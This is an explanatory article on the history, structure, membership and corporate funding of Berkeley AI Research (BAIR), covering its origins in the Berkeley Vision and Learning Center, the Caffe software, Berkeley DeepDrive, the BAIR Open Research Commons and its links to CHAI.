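# Berkeley AI Research (BAIR): founding, structure and history

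## What kind of organization BAIR is

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) is a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, for computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, robotics and planning. It began in 2016 as the successor to a smaller vision and learning center. At its last published count, it had more than thirty professors and about two hundred graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. BAIR is an umbrella lab whose many research groups share a name, space and program but keep their own funding and choose their own research.

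People who read alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, often come across BAIR's name. Some professors in that field, such as Stuart Russell, who leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), advise BAIR students, and the lab's blog publishes alignment work alongside its other research. One post describes a robot waiter whose reward counts only the dishes it serves, so it is indifferent to anything its designers forgot to include. Another presents soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that Berkeley and Google developed together and tested on real robots. This is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Both posts carry the BAIR name, but a reader can learn little from that name alone about who chose or funded the work.

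### How Berkeley does AI research

The permanent structure of an American university is its departments, which hire professors, admit students and set degree requirements. Most AI research at Berkeley happens in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), a department with two semi-autonomous divisions. UC Berkeley EECS's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) lists over 50 professors and about 225 graduate students in computer science, and about 70 professors and 350 graduate students in electrical engineering. The chancellor appoints the department chair on the recommendation of the dean of engineering, who first consults the department's faculty.

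Research groups do the department's research. Each consists of one professor and the students, postdocs and grants that he or she is responsible for. A doctoral student usually spends the first two semesters going to group meetings and trying out projects, and must then choose a permanent adviser. Students who cannot find one have to leave the program. The choice of adviser largely determines a student's subject and source of income. The adviser supervises the research, decides when the thesis is ready and is the first person the student turns to about money. After the first year, students are typically supported by a paid research appointment. If an adviser's grants run short, the student may teach more or take a summer internship, and the department has limited funds to cover a temporary gap.

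Ken Goldberg's AUTOLab, which studies how robots handle objects, is a fairly large example. It has about 4 postdocs, 8 doctoral students and up to 25 undergraduates, with eight to ten robot arms, according to UC Berkeley's *Lab Manager (9602C)*, a 2026 job advertisement. The group spans two departments, because Goldberg's home department is Industrial Engineering and Operations Research, but he also has a joint appointment in EECS, where almost all of his students are.

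Besides departments and groups, the university has units with names like "center", "institute" and "laboratory". A "center" usually means a unit with its own director, subject and budget, whose members mostly belong to other units too. CHAI is one example. The official terms are more precise. The University of California's *Research Units* defines an "organized research unit" as an academic unit that supports interdisciplinary research alongside the departments. Such a unit can seek outside grants and run conferences, but it needs special permission from the university's president to offer courses for credit. A laboratory counts as an organized research unit only if it serves several departments; if nearly all its professors come from one, it is a "departmental laboratory". A campus can also approve a center that is not an organized research unit, and can require it to have a director, an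 advisory committee and regular reviews, for example.

No public document appears to settle which of these BAIR is. The category matters because it determines who can inspect or close the lab. The University of California's *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) forbids organized research units to continue without periodic review, but it does not cover departmental laboratories. If BAIR has ever gone through such a review, the result is not easy to find.

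### What separates an umbrella lab from its neighbors

BAIR is an umbrella lab, so it lacks some of the powers of a department, especially over jobs and degrees. It also differs from a single-subject center, where the director starts with a question and gathers people who want to work on it. BAIR covers whatever its professors study, and two of them can pursue opposing research programs without breaking any of the lab's rules.

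BAIR differs more sharply from a company lab, which employs its researchers, pays for their computers, and can move them to another project or decide not to publish their findings. BAIR's professors are colleagues of its directors and don't report to them. A professor with a grant answers to the funder for that project and to the university as an employer.

Berkeley also has its own alternative, the five-year systems lab, which is the most useful comparison because some professors work in both. Typically, three to five professors from different specialties share a space with their students, build a working system that outsiders can adopt, and close the lab after about five years, which is also about how long a doctorate takes. They then pick a new problem and recruit new students. The AMPLab (Algorithms, Machines and People Lab), officially launched in 2011, followed this pattern. It worked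 on analyzing very large data sets and became known for Apache Spark, software that spreads such analysis over many machines. In 2017 Berkeley launched RISELab as the AMPLab's successor, with the new goal of building computers that make intelligent decisions in real time.

BAIR has no announced end date and is not organized around building a single system. It began with several times as many professors as a systems lab, and ten years later it is still graduating students under the same name. A permanent lab attracts students and money more easily as its name grows, but nothing in its design forces people to stop and judge its work. Closing a lab on schedule gives them an occasion to judge whether its system was any good, but the next lab has to build a new reputation.

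The two kinds of lab overlap. The BAIR Blog republished a RISELab post about Ray RLlib, a software library for training many AI agents at once. Ion Stoica, one of AMPLab's three directors, advised a member of BAIR's 2026 graduating class. A professor can put the same group's work under more than one lab's name, so neither case required anyone to change labs.

### Who decides what

No public document describes a formal role for BAIR in hiring or admissions. Professors hold their posts in departments, and doctoral applications go to the department as well. *How are PhD applications reviewed?*, a guide from the Computing Research Association, describes the usual American practice, in which a faculty committee oversees the decisions, professors in the applicant's area often read the files, and the outcome can depend on whether those professors have money and room for another student. BAIR's professors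 therefore probably have a great deal of influence, as members of their departments, over who comes to Berkeley to study AI.

Most funding goes to individual research groups. Professors apply for grants, and a College of Engineering office, not BAIR, handles research administration for the college's faculty. BAIR has one source of income of its own, an industrial affiliate program called the BAIR Open Research Commons. In such programs, companies pay a membership fee for access to a university lab's researchers and joint projects. When BAIR announced the program, it wrote that the companies' initial funding would support its facilities and more than twenty joint projects. How the lab divides the money between the two, and who approves the split, is not public.

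The Commons is also the best test of whether BAIR directs research, because if the lab's leaders chose topics anywhere, they would presumably do so in their own program. The published procedure does not give them that role. Berkeley students lead the design of projects, and their home departments must approve the research before it begins. Facebook AI (2019) described its share of the program as groups of three, each with a BAIR student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher, with a committee of Facebook scientists responsible for identifying suitable projects. BAIR's directors may well have helped make introductions, and they presumably negotiated the overall agreement, but neither account includes a veto over topics.

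The resource BAIR most clearly controls is space, or at least it was when BAIR moved into Berkeley Way West, a campus building where it had 27,000 square feet. Desks were scarce enough that someone had to choose who got them, but there is no public record of who chose or by what rules.

BAIR has had several directors and co-directors, and a steering committee of professors. Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research* names Trevor Darrell as co-director, and *Pieter Abbeel*, a profile from the University of California technology institute CITRIS, gives Abbeel the same title. No published charter sets out what the directors or the committee may decide, how long they serve or who picks them. Their visible role has been to speak for the lab. Jitendra Malik, a founding director, announced Facebook's participation in the Commons in May 2019, and Darrell welcomed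 Wave Computing, a chip company, to the program's advisory board. They probably also settle questions about space, events and shared funds, but there is no sign that they can tell another professor what to study.

### How many people belong

BAIR doesn't hire people, so a count of its members depends on what "belonging" means. Few counts exist, and they are rather old.

The earliest figures date from October 2016, when Huawei (2016) announced a research partnership with what it called the "newly founded" lab. BAIR then had over two dozen faculty and more than one hundred graduate students. BAIR's announcement of the Commons, last updated in November 2020, lists over 30 faculty and 200 graduate students and postdocs "affiliated with BAIR". The number of students seems to have grown much faster than the number of faculty, but only the later figure includes postdocs, so the number of students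 less than doubled. The later figures may also predate November 2020, since the announcement first appeared in 2019 and BAIR could have updated the list of companies without recounting its members.

According to the same announcement, the new lab was to have places for more than a dozen faculty and 120 students, and an equal number for visitors from companies and other BAIR labs. Fierce Electronics printed the same figures before the building opened, so they describe a plan rather than actual occupancy. Under that plan, well over a third of the affiliated faculty, and probably more than half, would have no place in BAIR's own space, nor would roughly two in five of the students and postdocs. Those people kept working wherever their groups already were. For them, membership meant a listing, a mailing list, a blog, perhaps seminars, and an affiliation on their papers.

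BAIR does not seem to have published a newer total. Robohub's *BAIR Blog*, a profile on a robotics news site, still uses the 2016 wording about two dozen faculty and a hundred students. An anonymous web history, *House · UC Berkeley / BAIR (Berkeley AI Research)*, puts the lab at roughly 50 faculty and nearly 600 researchers by 2025 but cites no source for either number. It is hard to trust because it dates BAIR's creation to around 2014, two years too early, and gives the lab's starting size as about 30 faculty and 200 students, which is the count from the Commons announcement. Six hundred researchers would also exceed the entire graduate enrollment of EECS, about 575.

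The figure of 600 researchers is still possible. BAIR also includes groups in other departments, and the total depends on who counts as a researcher. AUTOLab, for example, has 12 members counting postdocs and doctoral students, and as many as 37 with undergraduates included. But the figure remains unconfirmed until BAIR publishes a count and explains whom it includes.

### The class of 2026

The number of graduates gives a better, though indirect, check on BAIR's present size. BAIR (2026) published profiles of 37 new or soon-to-be PhDs. If a doctorate takes five or six years and every graduate appears, a class of 37 fits a lab with about 185 to 220 doctoral students. This estimate is crude, because some graduates may not have been profiled and later entering classes may be larger than the one now leaving. Still, it is much closer to the old official count than to 600.

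The 37 students name 31 different advisers, and nine students have two advisers each. Darrell has the most students, with five. This spread is what one would expect of an umbrella organization of many small groups.

By the students' own descriptions, about ten work on robots, self-driving vehicles or traffic, eight on language models, seven on computer vision and generative models, and five on speech, biology or medicine. The rest are hard to group. Lucy Revina designs specialized chips, Melissa Pan studies the energy costs of AI systems, and Toby Yegian's work includes a form of 3D printing. Their work doesn't fit neatly into the five fields BAIR lists when describing itself.

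Twenty-three of the graduates list a next step. Four of them list only a university post: an assistant professorship at UCLA, a postdoc at Princeton, and a postdoc and a fellowship at Stanford. Haozhi Qi lists both Amazon and a faculty job at the University of Chicago. Nearly all the others are going into industry. One graduate each is joining OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which all develop large AI models, and two are joining the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Thirteen more graduates filled in "looking for" instead, though one of them is recruiting for a start-up and another wishes readers a great PhD journey. One graduate lists no plans.

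Only one of the 37, Niklas Lauffer, lists AI safety as a main focus. Russell and Sanjit Seshia advised his research on the risks that arise when several AI agents interact, and he is joining Google DeepMind. A few others work on related problems. Lisa Dunlap, who is joining Anthropic, audits generative models, and Grace Luo works on interpreting and controlling them. Russell's other student in the class, Hanlin Zhu, who was also advised by Jiantao Jiao, worked on understanding and improving the reasoning of large language models and is joining OpenAI.

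## How BAIR was founded, 2015 to 2017

BAIR grew out of the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC), which Trevor Darrell directed. It is unclear when the BVLC began. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) named it as the maintainer of the Caffe software, so it existed by August of that year. The BVLC's GitHub account also holds a project last updated in March 2014, which hints at an earlier start, but someone could have moved the project there later.

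Besides Darrell, the center's faculty included Jitendra Malik, Pieter Abbeel and Ren Ng, the founder of the camera company Lytro. Their names appear in *The Caffe Deep Learning Framework*, the Embedded Vision Alliance's interview with three of the center's software developers. At the BVLC's retreat in November 2015, Alexei Efros, another vision professor, presented a program that guesses the year of a yearbook photo almost as well as an expert could.

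The retreat was partly for companies, with guests from Siemens, Samsung, Huawei, Yahoo, Adobe, Intel and Amazon's search subsidiary A9, among others. Much of the program was about robots. The researchers saw recent successes, such as software that captions pictures, as steps toward robots that could communicate with people in ordinary language. They didn't all agree on how fast the field was moving. Malik and Efros had a wager, called the Gelato Bet, about how well deep learning would label the regions of an image.

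### Caffe and a shared method

People outside Berkeley knew the BVLC mainly for Caffe, free software for deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. A user listed a network's layers in a configuration file, and Caffe trained and ran the network on either an ordinary processor or a much faster graphics chip, so researchers could try a new design without rewriting the underlying code.

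Caffe began as an attempt to reproduce AlexNet, the neural network that won ImageNet, the main image recognition contest, in 2012. Many groups spent the following year trying to reproduce it, and Yangqing Jia, a doctoral student in Darrell's group, and Jeff Donahue succeeded. The group published its code and trained models in 2013 as DeCAF. Caffe, a faster and more general replacement, followed that December.

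Caffe appealed to users partly because it was fast. Jia and colleagues reported that it could process more than 40 million images a day on one graphics chip. The ability to share trained networks mattered at least as much. In September 2014 the developers opened a "Model Zoo", from which anyone could download a network that another group had trained and then fine-tune it, meaning continue its training on new data. One Caffe tutorial shows how to retrain an object-recognition network to recognize the style of a photograph.

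By the time of the interview, 162 people had contributed to the code, although only the three Berkeley developers could approve changes. The developers told the Embedded Vision Alliance that Caffe's users included Facebook, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Tesla, MIT, Stanford and Oxford. Programmers have made about 18,700 copies of the project on GitHub to work on, which also suggests very wide use.

Deep learning, the method behind Caffe, also helps explain why a vision center could become a general AI lab. Vision researchers used to design by hand the features a program looked for in an image, such as edges and corners, and language researchers designed quite different ones for text. A deep network learns its own features from examples, so much the same mathematics and software works on pixels, words or a robot's movements. A student in one field can therefore use what a student in another has built.

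This was already happening at Berkeley in two projects from 2015, before BAIR existed. Abbeel and Darrell worked together on BRETT, a robot that learned tasks such as putting a hanger on a rack and opening a bottle. Abbeel stressed in Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Develops 'Deep Learning' for Robot* (2015) that exactly the same software had learned every task, so nobody would have to reprogram the robot for a new one.

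The other project combined vision and language. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced a system that answers questions about pictures. "Where is the dog?" shares parts with both "where is the cat?" and "what color is the dog?", so the system assembles a network for each question from smaller, reusable ones trained together. Darrell and Dan Klein, who led Berkeley's natural language processing group, were coauthors.

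### Who joined

BAIR was meant to cover more than the BVLC had. When Huawei announced its partnership with the lab, it listed the same five fields that BAIR does, but called one "research planning". This is probably a mistake for "planning", the branch of AI that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

Huawei named fields rather than professors, and there seems to be no public list of the groups that joined in 2016. Some are easy to identify, including the vision groups led by Darrell, Malik and Efros, and Abbeel's Robot Learning Lab. All four professors had taken part in the BVLC. Another is the InterACT Lab, run by Anca Dragan, who says she helped to found BAIR. Her lab draws on planning and control theory to design robots that work around people. Klein's group is the most likely one for language, given his work with Darrell, but it is not certain that he joined at the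 very start.

The machine learning groups are harder to identify, partly because nearly everyone in the other fields was also doing machine learning by 2016. Michael Jordan, one of the AMPLab's three directors, was Berkeley's best-known machine learning researcher and is a likely early member. *House · UC Berkeley*, the anonymous web history, describes BAIR as bringing together researchers from EECS, the statistics department and the International Computer Science Institute, a separate research institute in Berkeley. This is plausible because Darrell led the institute's vision group until 2014, but the page is unreliable on other points.

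### The founding date

The evidence supports a founding date in 2016, probably between the spring and early October. Berkeley's researchers were still using the old name in early 2016. The Embedded Vision Alliance interview advertises a Caffe tutorial on May 2, 2016, with teachers from the "Vision and Learning Center". The interview may have taken place some months earlier, because one of the questions mentions an "upcoming February tutorial". On October 11, Huawei called BAIR "newly founded" and gave the address of the lab's website.

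The tutorial does not strictly prove that BAIR didn't exist yet, because an old name can stay in use after the thing it refers to is gone. Caffe's files, for example, kept the BVLC's name for at least several months after Huawei's announcement. Berkeley AI Research's *BVLC -> BAIR*, a change to those files, then replaced the old name with the new one and described BAIR as the BVLC's successor. Debian's *New upstream version 1.0.0*, a comparison of two versions of Caffe, lists the BVLC as developer in the fifth "release candidate", a nearly finished test version, and BAIR in version 1.0.

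The lab changed its name no later than April 17, 2017. On that day Zhou (2017), in *control*, updated the description of Caffe in Debian, a free operating system, and gave the lab's new name as the reason. The change may have come earlier, since the date only marks when the developers updated their files. Even after the update, several files used "BAIR/BVLC", and the GitHub account still has the old name.

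*House · UC Berkeley* dates the founding to "around 2014", which is hard to reconcile with these documents. The press still described Darrell as director of the BVLC a year after that, and Huawei called the lab "newly founded" two years after.

The mistake of thinking that BAIR existed in 2014, if it is one, is easy to understand, because the update to Caffe also changed names from before 2016. In the acknowledgments, the "BVLC members" thanked for their work on the software became "BAIR members". They included Jia, who had left for Google by early 2016, and Ross Girshick, who had also left Berkeley. The Caffe website now describes the software as a BAIR project and includes a request to cite the 2014 paper.

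One could also argue for an earlier date by counting the BVLC as the same lab under another name. Zhou called the change a "rename", Berkeley's own developers called BAIR a "successor", and Huawei called it "newly founded". Each description has some merit. Darrell, Malik and Abbeel carried on, as did Caffe, and Huawei had been a guest of the BVLC before funding BAIR.

But "rename" leaves out the change in scope. The new lab included whole fields that the BVLC's name did not cover, and it announced themes that ran across those fields: deep learning that combines several kinds of data, "human-compatible AI", and links between AI, the other sciences and the humanities. So "successor" is the most accurate of the three words. Since BAIR is an umbrella lab, founding it mainly meant that existing groups agreed to appear under one name, and this quite possibly happened over several months rather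 than on a particular day.

### The BAIR Blog

The lab's blog followed in 2017. Its exact launch date is uncertain, but it was running by August. *My Third Berkeley AI Research Blog Post* (2020), by a contributor to the blog, lists an article from that month as the first of the contributor's three posts.

Robohub, which republishes some of the posts, describes the blog as a place where BAIR's students, postdocs and professors explain their findings and views of the field to a general audience. The contributor's third article, from 2020, is a typical example. It sorts several of the lab's robot projects by method. Some robots learn to act directly, either by imitating a demonstration or by trial and error. Others first learn to predict the effects of their actions and use those predictions to choose what to do. The contributor wanted readers to learn that there is more than one reasonable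 way to approach a robotics problem.

Any group in BAIR can write for the lab's blog, and the posts appear under BAIR's name. That makes the blog a more natural shared product for an umbrella lab than software like Caffe, which came from one professor's group and lost its developers' support in 2018.

### Founders and directors

At least three professors have some claim to being founders of BAIR. Their claims are compatible because none of them is said to have founded it alone. However, the claims all come from announcements and biographies published later, and people often write such biographies themselves.

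Darrell has the strongest claim to having founded BAIR. According to a 2025 speaker biography published by the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, he founded BAIR and co-leads it. He works on computer vision and machine learning, particularly object detection and models that can learn from only a few examples, and came to Berkeley from MIT in 2008. Unlike the other claims, his has support from before BAIR existed, because Campus Technology described him as director of the BVLC in 2015. However, the biography is not perfectly reliable on dates, since it gives 2014 for Caffe's release and the developers date the first release to December 2013.

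Malik is also a vision researcher. Facebook AI called him "a founding director of BAIR" in 2019, when he was a research director at Facebook as well as a Berkeley professor. His group is known for normalized cuts, a method of dividing an image into regions. He and Darrell had already worked together on R-CNN, a 2014 system that finds the parts of an image that might contain an object and uses a neural network to identify what is in each. Their co-authors were Girshick and Donahue, who both contributed to Caffe, so the two founders' groups were sharing students and ideas before BAIR was founded.

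Dragan makes the more modest claim that she "helped found" the lab, according to her biography on Edge, a website where scientists discuss their ideas. The biography also lists her as a member of the lab's steering committee, but it dates from when she was an assistant professor, so she may have left since. She seems to be the only committee member whose name is public. Her field is human-robot interaction, with applications from assistive robots to self-driving cars, and she also had a senior role at CHAI.

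Abbeel was on the BVLC faculty, so he was very likely involved from the beginning, but his CITRIS profile describes him as co-director, not as a founder. He works on robotics and on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward.

Darrell and Abbeel are the most likely directors in 2026, although BAIR does not appear to have published a dated statement for this year. The most recent firm evidence is Darrell's biography, which uses the word "co-leads", so he had at least one colleague in the role in 2025. Abbeel is the only other person whose title sounds current, but his CITRIS profile is undated. Malik may also still be a director, because the title "founding director" means that he held the post at the start, not that he has since left it.

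## Company money, affiliated centers and buildings

BAIR's directors have also been some of its closest links to companies. Darrell has led a research consortium funded by carmakers, Malik was a research director at Facebook when it joined BAIR's affiliate program, and Abbeel has worked for Amazon since 2024. A company that makes a gift to the lab mostly gets goodwill and contact with researchers. Consortium members can also use the results commercially, affiliate members get joint projects and desks at the lab, and a company that hires a professor gets some of that professor's working time.

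### Huawei's gift and the 2019 ban

In October 2016, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei made the first known corporate gift to BAIR by name. Its AI research unit, Noah's Ark Laboratory, gave $1 million for work on subjects such as deep learning, language processing and computer vision. Huawei called this a "strategic partnership" in which the two research teams would cooperate closely, but its announcement does not specify any projects, deadlines or rights to the results.

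On January 28, 2019, the US Department of Justice announced criminal charges against Huawei, including theft of trade secrets and sanctions violations. Berkeley suspended new research projects with the company two days later, according to VOA's *Top US University Suspends New Research Projects with Chinese Telecom Giant Huawei*. Randy Katz, the vice chancellor for research, made the decision, which applied to the whole campus. Huawei was one of Berkeley's largest corporate donors and had given about $9 million over eight years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major U.S. research universities are cutting ties with Chinese telecom giant Huawei*.

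Berkeley did not cancel its existing agreements with Huawei. Binkley reported in *US colleges halt work with Huawei following federal charges* that these were worth $7.8 million and that officials said most of the money supported research centers rather than specific projects. In July 2019 the University of California went further and barred all its campuses from starting or renewing any engagement with Huawei or its subsidiaries. UC Merced's *Huawei Moratorium* lists gifts, contracts and consortium membership among the barred engagements.

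There is no documented effect on BAIR. The Los Angeles Times reported that Huawei's partnership in Berkeley's AI research would continue "for now" because the company had already funded it. The article doesn't name BAIR, and it says the donors included Intel and Google, so the partnership may have been with another lab, such as RISELab. The gift to BAIR was about a ninth of Huawei's total, and BAIR may well have spent it by then.

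If the ban affected BAIR, it probably did so by keeping Huawei out of the affiliate program, which started about three months later, though Huawei might not have joined anyway. Alibaba joined, so BAIR was still open to Chinese companies in general.

Foreign money has since become a larger risk for the campus. In April 2026 the National Science Foundation, a major federal research funder, suspended 18 Berkeley grants in a dispute over foreign funding, but Newsday reported that only one of the suspensions mentioned money from China. It is unclear whether any BAIR professors held these grants.

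### Berkeley DeepDrive

Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), which works on AI for cars, began in 2016 as a consortium, in which several companies pay into a common pool and share access to the research. Carmakers were then trying to catch up with Google's self-driving vehicles. Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Nvidia, Samsung, Qualcomm and Panasonic each contributed $300,000, according to Clark's *Driver's Ed* (2016). The total of $2.1 million was meant to support 20 to 30 graduate students a year, or about $70,000 to $105,000 per student. At that rate, Huawei's gift to BAIR would have paid for ten to fourteen students for one year.

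Berkeley chose the projects. The companies could comment on proposals, meet the researchers and turn any results into products without negotiating another license. Clark lists planned work on custom chips for vision, software that predicts what a pedestrian will do, and driving on unusual terrain. Some of the money was for Caffe.

Members could contribute driving footage as well as money. Nexar, which makes an app that turns phones into dashboard cameras, joined in October 2016, after tracking more than 20 million miles of driving. Darrell wanted such footage because a vision system has to work in many kinds of light, weather and traffic, and a university would struggle to record them all itself. The Auto Channel's *Nexar Joins Berkeley DeepDrive Consortium to Shape the Future Of Driving* (2016) also lists Bosch, Honda and Hyundai as sponsors at the time. The car parts maker ZF joined in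 2017, according to Gardner Web's *ZF Joins Berkley AI Consortium*.

Continental, another parts maker, signed a five-year agreement in 2018. In *Continental strengthens AI research partnership with University of California*, Francis (2018) quotes a Continental manager on two benefits: the company's employees could work on BDD research teams, and it could identify potential hires early. In the first year, Continental concentrated on testing safety-critical AI systems and running neural networks with less memory.

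BDD is a separate center, connected to BAIR mainly through Darrell. The university's Institute of Transportation Studies manages it. BDD already had sponsors in March 2016, when Berkeley's vision researchers were still using the BVLC name. Darrell was its faculty director, and Abbeel was one of its principal investigators. Its associate directors were Ken Goldberg and Thomas West, who ran a transportation research program at Berkeley. A student in Darrell's group could therefore belong to BAIR while carmakers paid for the work through another part of the university.

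Two years after the Huawei ban, the BDD consortium still listed Huawei's American subsidiary, Futurewei, as a sponsor, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.C. Berkeley Advised Chinese Government on Economic Decisions* (2021). Futurewei may have had a long agreement, like Continental's, that had not yet run out, or BDD may not have updated its website.

### The BAIR Open Research Commons

Universities have run industrial affiliate programs for decades. Stanford's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982) describes them as a way for companies to discuss "pre-competitive" research with professors and students, meaning research that rival companies can still talk about openly. Membership fees support the program as a whole rather than particular results.

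In the BAIR Commons, a student-led project can start once the member company has paid its fee and the student's department has approved the research. The company can then provide advice, data and computing power. Afterward, the program expects the team to publish its findings and release its code. All work, data and results from the campus are non-exclusive, so a member company can't keep them from its competitors.

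Berkeley and the companies jointly own any intellectual property, such as patents, but it is less clear which companies share in a given project. BAIR wrote that "the parties" would share it equally, which suggests that Berkeley and Facebook would own the results of a Facebook project. According to Fierce Electronics, Berkeley would share the property from every project with all of its commercial partners, so Amazon and Google would also have a stake in that project. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to bring its best ideas to the program. The membership agreement would settle the question, but it does not appear to be public.

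The terms promise non-exclusive results only for "on-campus" work. A student who spends the summer at a member company presumably works under that company's rules, even if the subject is similar to their campus research.

Members can also use "lablets", shared workspaces for university and company researchers inside BAIR's rooms. This may be worth more to a company than the formal rights, because a visiting researcher can hear about an idea months before the paper is published, and can also hear about the experiments that failed.

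BAIR's announcement does not give the fee. For comparison, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's Industry Affiliates Program charges $150,000 or $300,000 a year for two of its membership levels, and $75,000 more if a member sends a visiting scholar. A large member of the Commons may well pay more than that in total. Facebook planned up to eight projects a year for five years, according to Facebook AI. If each project supported one student at BDD's cost per student, eight would cost roughly $560,000 to $840,000 a year. This is a rough guess, since a project could need several students or only part of one student's time.

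In June 2019 the members were Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing. By November 2020 Alibaba and Microsoft had joined and Wave was no longer listed, probably because it had filed for bankruptcy that April.

The program's membership in 2026 is uncertain. The most recent dated addition seems to be Clarifai (2024), an image-analysis software company that announced its membership that November. The program was still recruiting five years after it began, and it accepted companies much smaller than Google. Clarifai's announcement does not mention the other members, so it doesn't establish whether the six from 2020 had stayed.

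### Professors with company jobs

Facebook AI wrote that professors who worked at both Berkeley and the company, especially Malik, greatly helped create its partnership with BAIR.

In this kind of tie, the company pays the professor and gets expertise and knowledge of which students are good and what they are working on. The lab gets an advocate inside the company, but not necessarily any money. Malik expected BAIR's researchers to get "amazing computing resources" and unusual data from Facebook. He thought computing and data were the reason AI ideas from the 1980s had finally become useful.

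Malik had a leading role in both organizations when they made the deal, which raises an obvious concern about favoritism. There is no evidence that he favored Facebook, and the open terms limited how much it could have gained if he had. Piotr Dollár, not Malik, chaired the Facebook committee that looked for suitable projects. But it is not public who negotiated for Berkeley, or whether Malik stepped aside from any of the decisions.

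Abbeel joined Amazon more recently, in August 2024, when it licensed the robotics models of his start-up, Covariant, and hired the founders. In December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of its work on large language models, one of its main AI efforts. Amazon was on both of the early Commons lists. If it is still a member and Abbeel is still a co-director, BAIR has the same overlap as it had with Malik.

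### The argument over company influence

Sponsors of university research often ask to see results before publication, which can delay a paper for months. Darrell told Clark that DeepDrive had "no publication restrictions", so the research could move as fast as possible. Open publication especially helps students, who need papers to build a career, and it lets people outside the program read the work and often use the code. Abbeel added that the companies' experts could put academic ideas into practice without the professors having to found a start-up.

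A Berkeley spokesman told the Washington Free Beacon that BDD's sponsors all have equal access to commercial rights that other companies lack. A carmaker outside the consortium could read a BDD paper and still need a license to sell cars that use the invention.

Critics worry less about secrecy than about companies' ability to influence a field by funding some topics and not others. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined the CVs of 135 professors working on AI at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58 percent) had received money such as a grant or fellowship from a large technology company. In a group of 33 professors who worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie to the industry,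 counting jobs and internships.

These numbers suggest that company money is more than a marginal part of academic AI. They don't measure how much it changes the research, because a single fellowship counts the same as years of support for a whole group. The tobacco comparison also fits some research better than others. Tobacco companies paid for studies that cast doubt on the harm their products did, which is somewhat similar to Facebook funding a professor who studies its social effects, but not to Facebook funding one who teaches a robot to pick up a cup.

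There is direct evidence that companies affect the choice of topics at Berkeley, because the programs let them. BDD's sponsors comment on proposals, and Facebook's committee looked for projects that suited its aims. Continental's two first-year subjects were both things a car supplier would care about. One was how to test whether an AI system is reliable, so company influence can also favor safety work when a company needs it for its products.

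Both programs have safeguards against control by any one company. BDD pools its sponsors' money and leaves the final choice to Berkeley, while the Commons requires a student lead and department approval. Berkeley has similarly defended its foreign gifts, saying that its research remains unrestricted and public, according to The College Fix's *U.S. universities took $300M+ from watchlisted foreign entities, federal data shows*.

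The Huawei ban shows that the university can turn down a large donor, but it is weak evidence of independence because Berkeley acted after a federal indictment and the company's gifts were a tiny share of the university's research spending.

These safeguards don't help topics that no company wants to fund. Such work depends on government grants, foundations or a professor willing to do it cheaply. How serious this problem is at BAIR depends on what share of its groups' money comes from companies, which the lab does not appear to have published.

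Jobs may matter as much as grants. Most of BAIR's 2026 graduates who announced their plans were going into industry, so a student has reason to choose problems that companies value even if the government pays for the whole doctorate. Companies can also hire professors away. Clark gives the example of Uber, which partnered with Carnegie Mellon University in 2014 and had recruited academics from the university's lab by 2015.

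### Berkeley Way West and the Gateway

Some of the Commons money went to BAIR's facilities, and the lablets needed space. BAIR had been spread over four buildings before it moved to the eighth and top floor of Berkeley Way West, which the lab expected to open in the summer of 2019. Education Snapshots' *University of California, Berkeley College of Engineering* dates the project's completion to 2020, so either the project ran late or some of the work continued after people moved in.

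BAIR gave the floor's size as 27,000 square feet, but *UC Berkeley BAIR*, the design firm Blitz's account of the project, gives 22,000. BAIR may have counted stairs, elevators and service areas that Blitz left out, although Blitz describes its figure as covering the entire floor. Blitz agreed on the design with a large steering committee and a working group. It used walls that can be taken down and moved, which suits a lab whose groups grow and shrink with their grants. Blitz also intended the floor to be a place for BAIR to receive donors and guests.

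Berkeley has since built a much larger home for computing, the Barbara and Gerson Bakar Gateway. Construction began in 2022, and Tradeline's *University of California, Berkeley Builds Computing and Data Science Hub* (2023) put the cost at $650 million. The building has 367,270 square feet, more than thirteen times the size BAIR gives for its own floor. The first occupants were due in summer 2026, according to Construction Owners' *UC Berkeley's New Computing Hub Nears Opening* (2026). By October the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society had moved in, according to Metropolis's *UC Berkeley's Newest Building Is All About Human Interactions* (2026). The college has about 1,300 professors, staff and graduate students.

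BAIR has probably moved to the Gateway too, or will, but no announcement from the university or the lab seems to confirm it. Berkeley Startup Cluster's *AI & Robotics*, a page promoting the city to technology companies, describes the Gateway as home to both BAIR and the Sky Computing Lab, another Berkeley computing group. The page was online in June 2026, before the occupants were due, so it more likely describes a plan than a completed move. It also describes the building inaccurately, as Berkeley's "newest college". Some of BAIR's groups could have moved to the Gateway while others stayed in Berkeley Way West.

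## How alignment research came to belong to BAIR

Berkeley announced CHAI on August 29, 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Six weeks later, Huawei listed "human-compatible AI" among BAIR's themes. The shared wording is probably not a coincidence, because Abbeel and Dragan were involved in both organizations. But there is no sign that BAIR decided as a lab to take up alignment research, and as an umbrella lab it didn't need to make such a decision.

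CHAI raises its own money, and half of its founding professors worked at other universities. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the launch, listed the founders as Russell, Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

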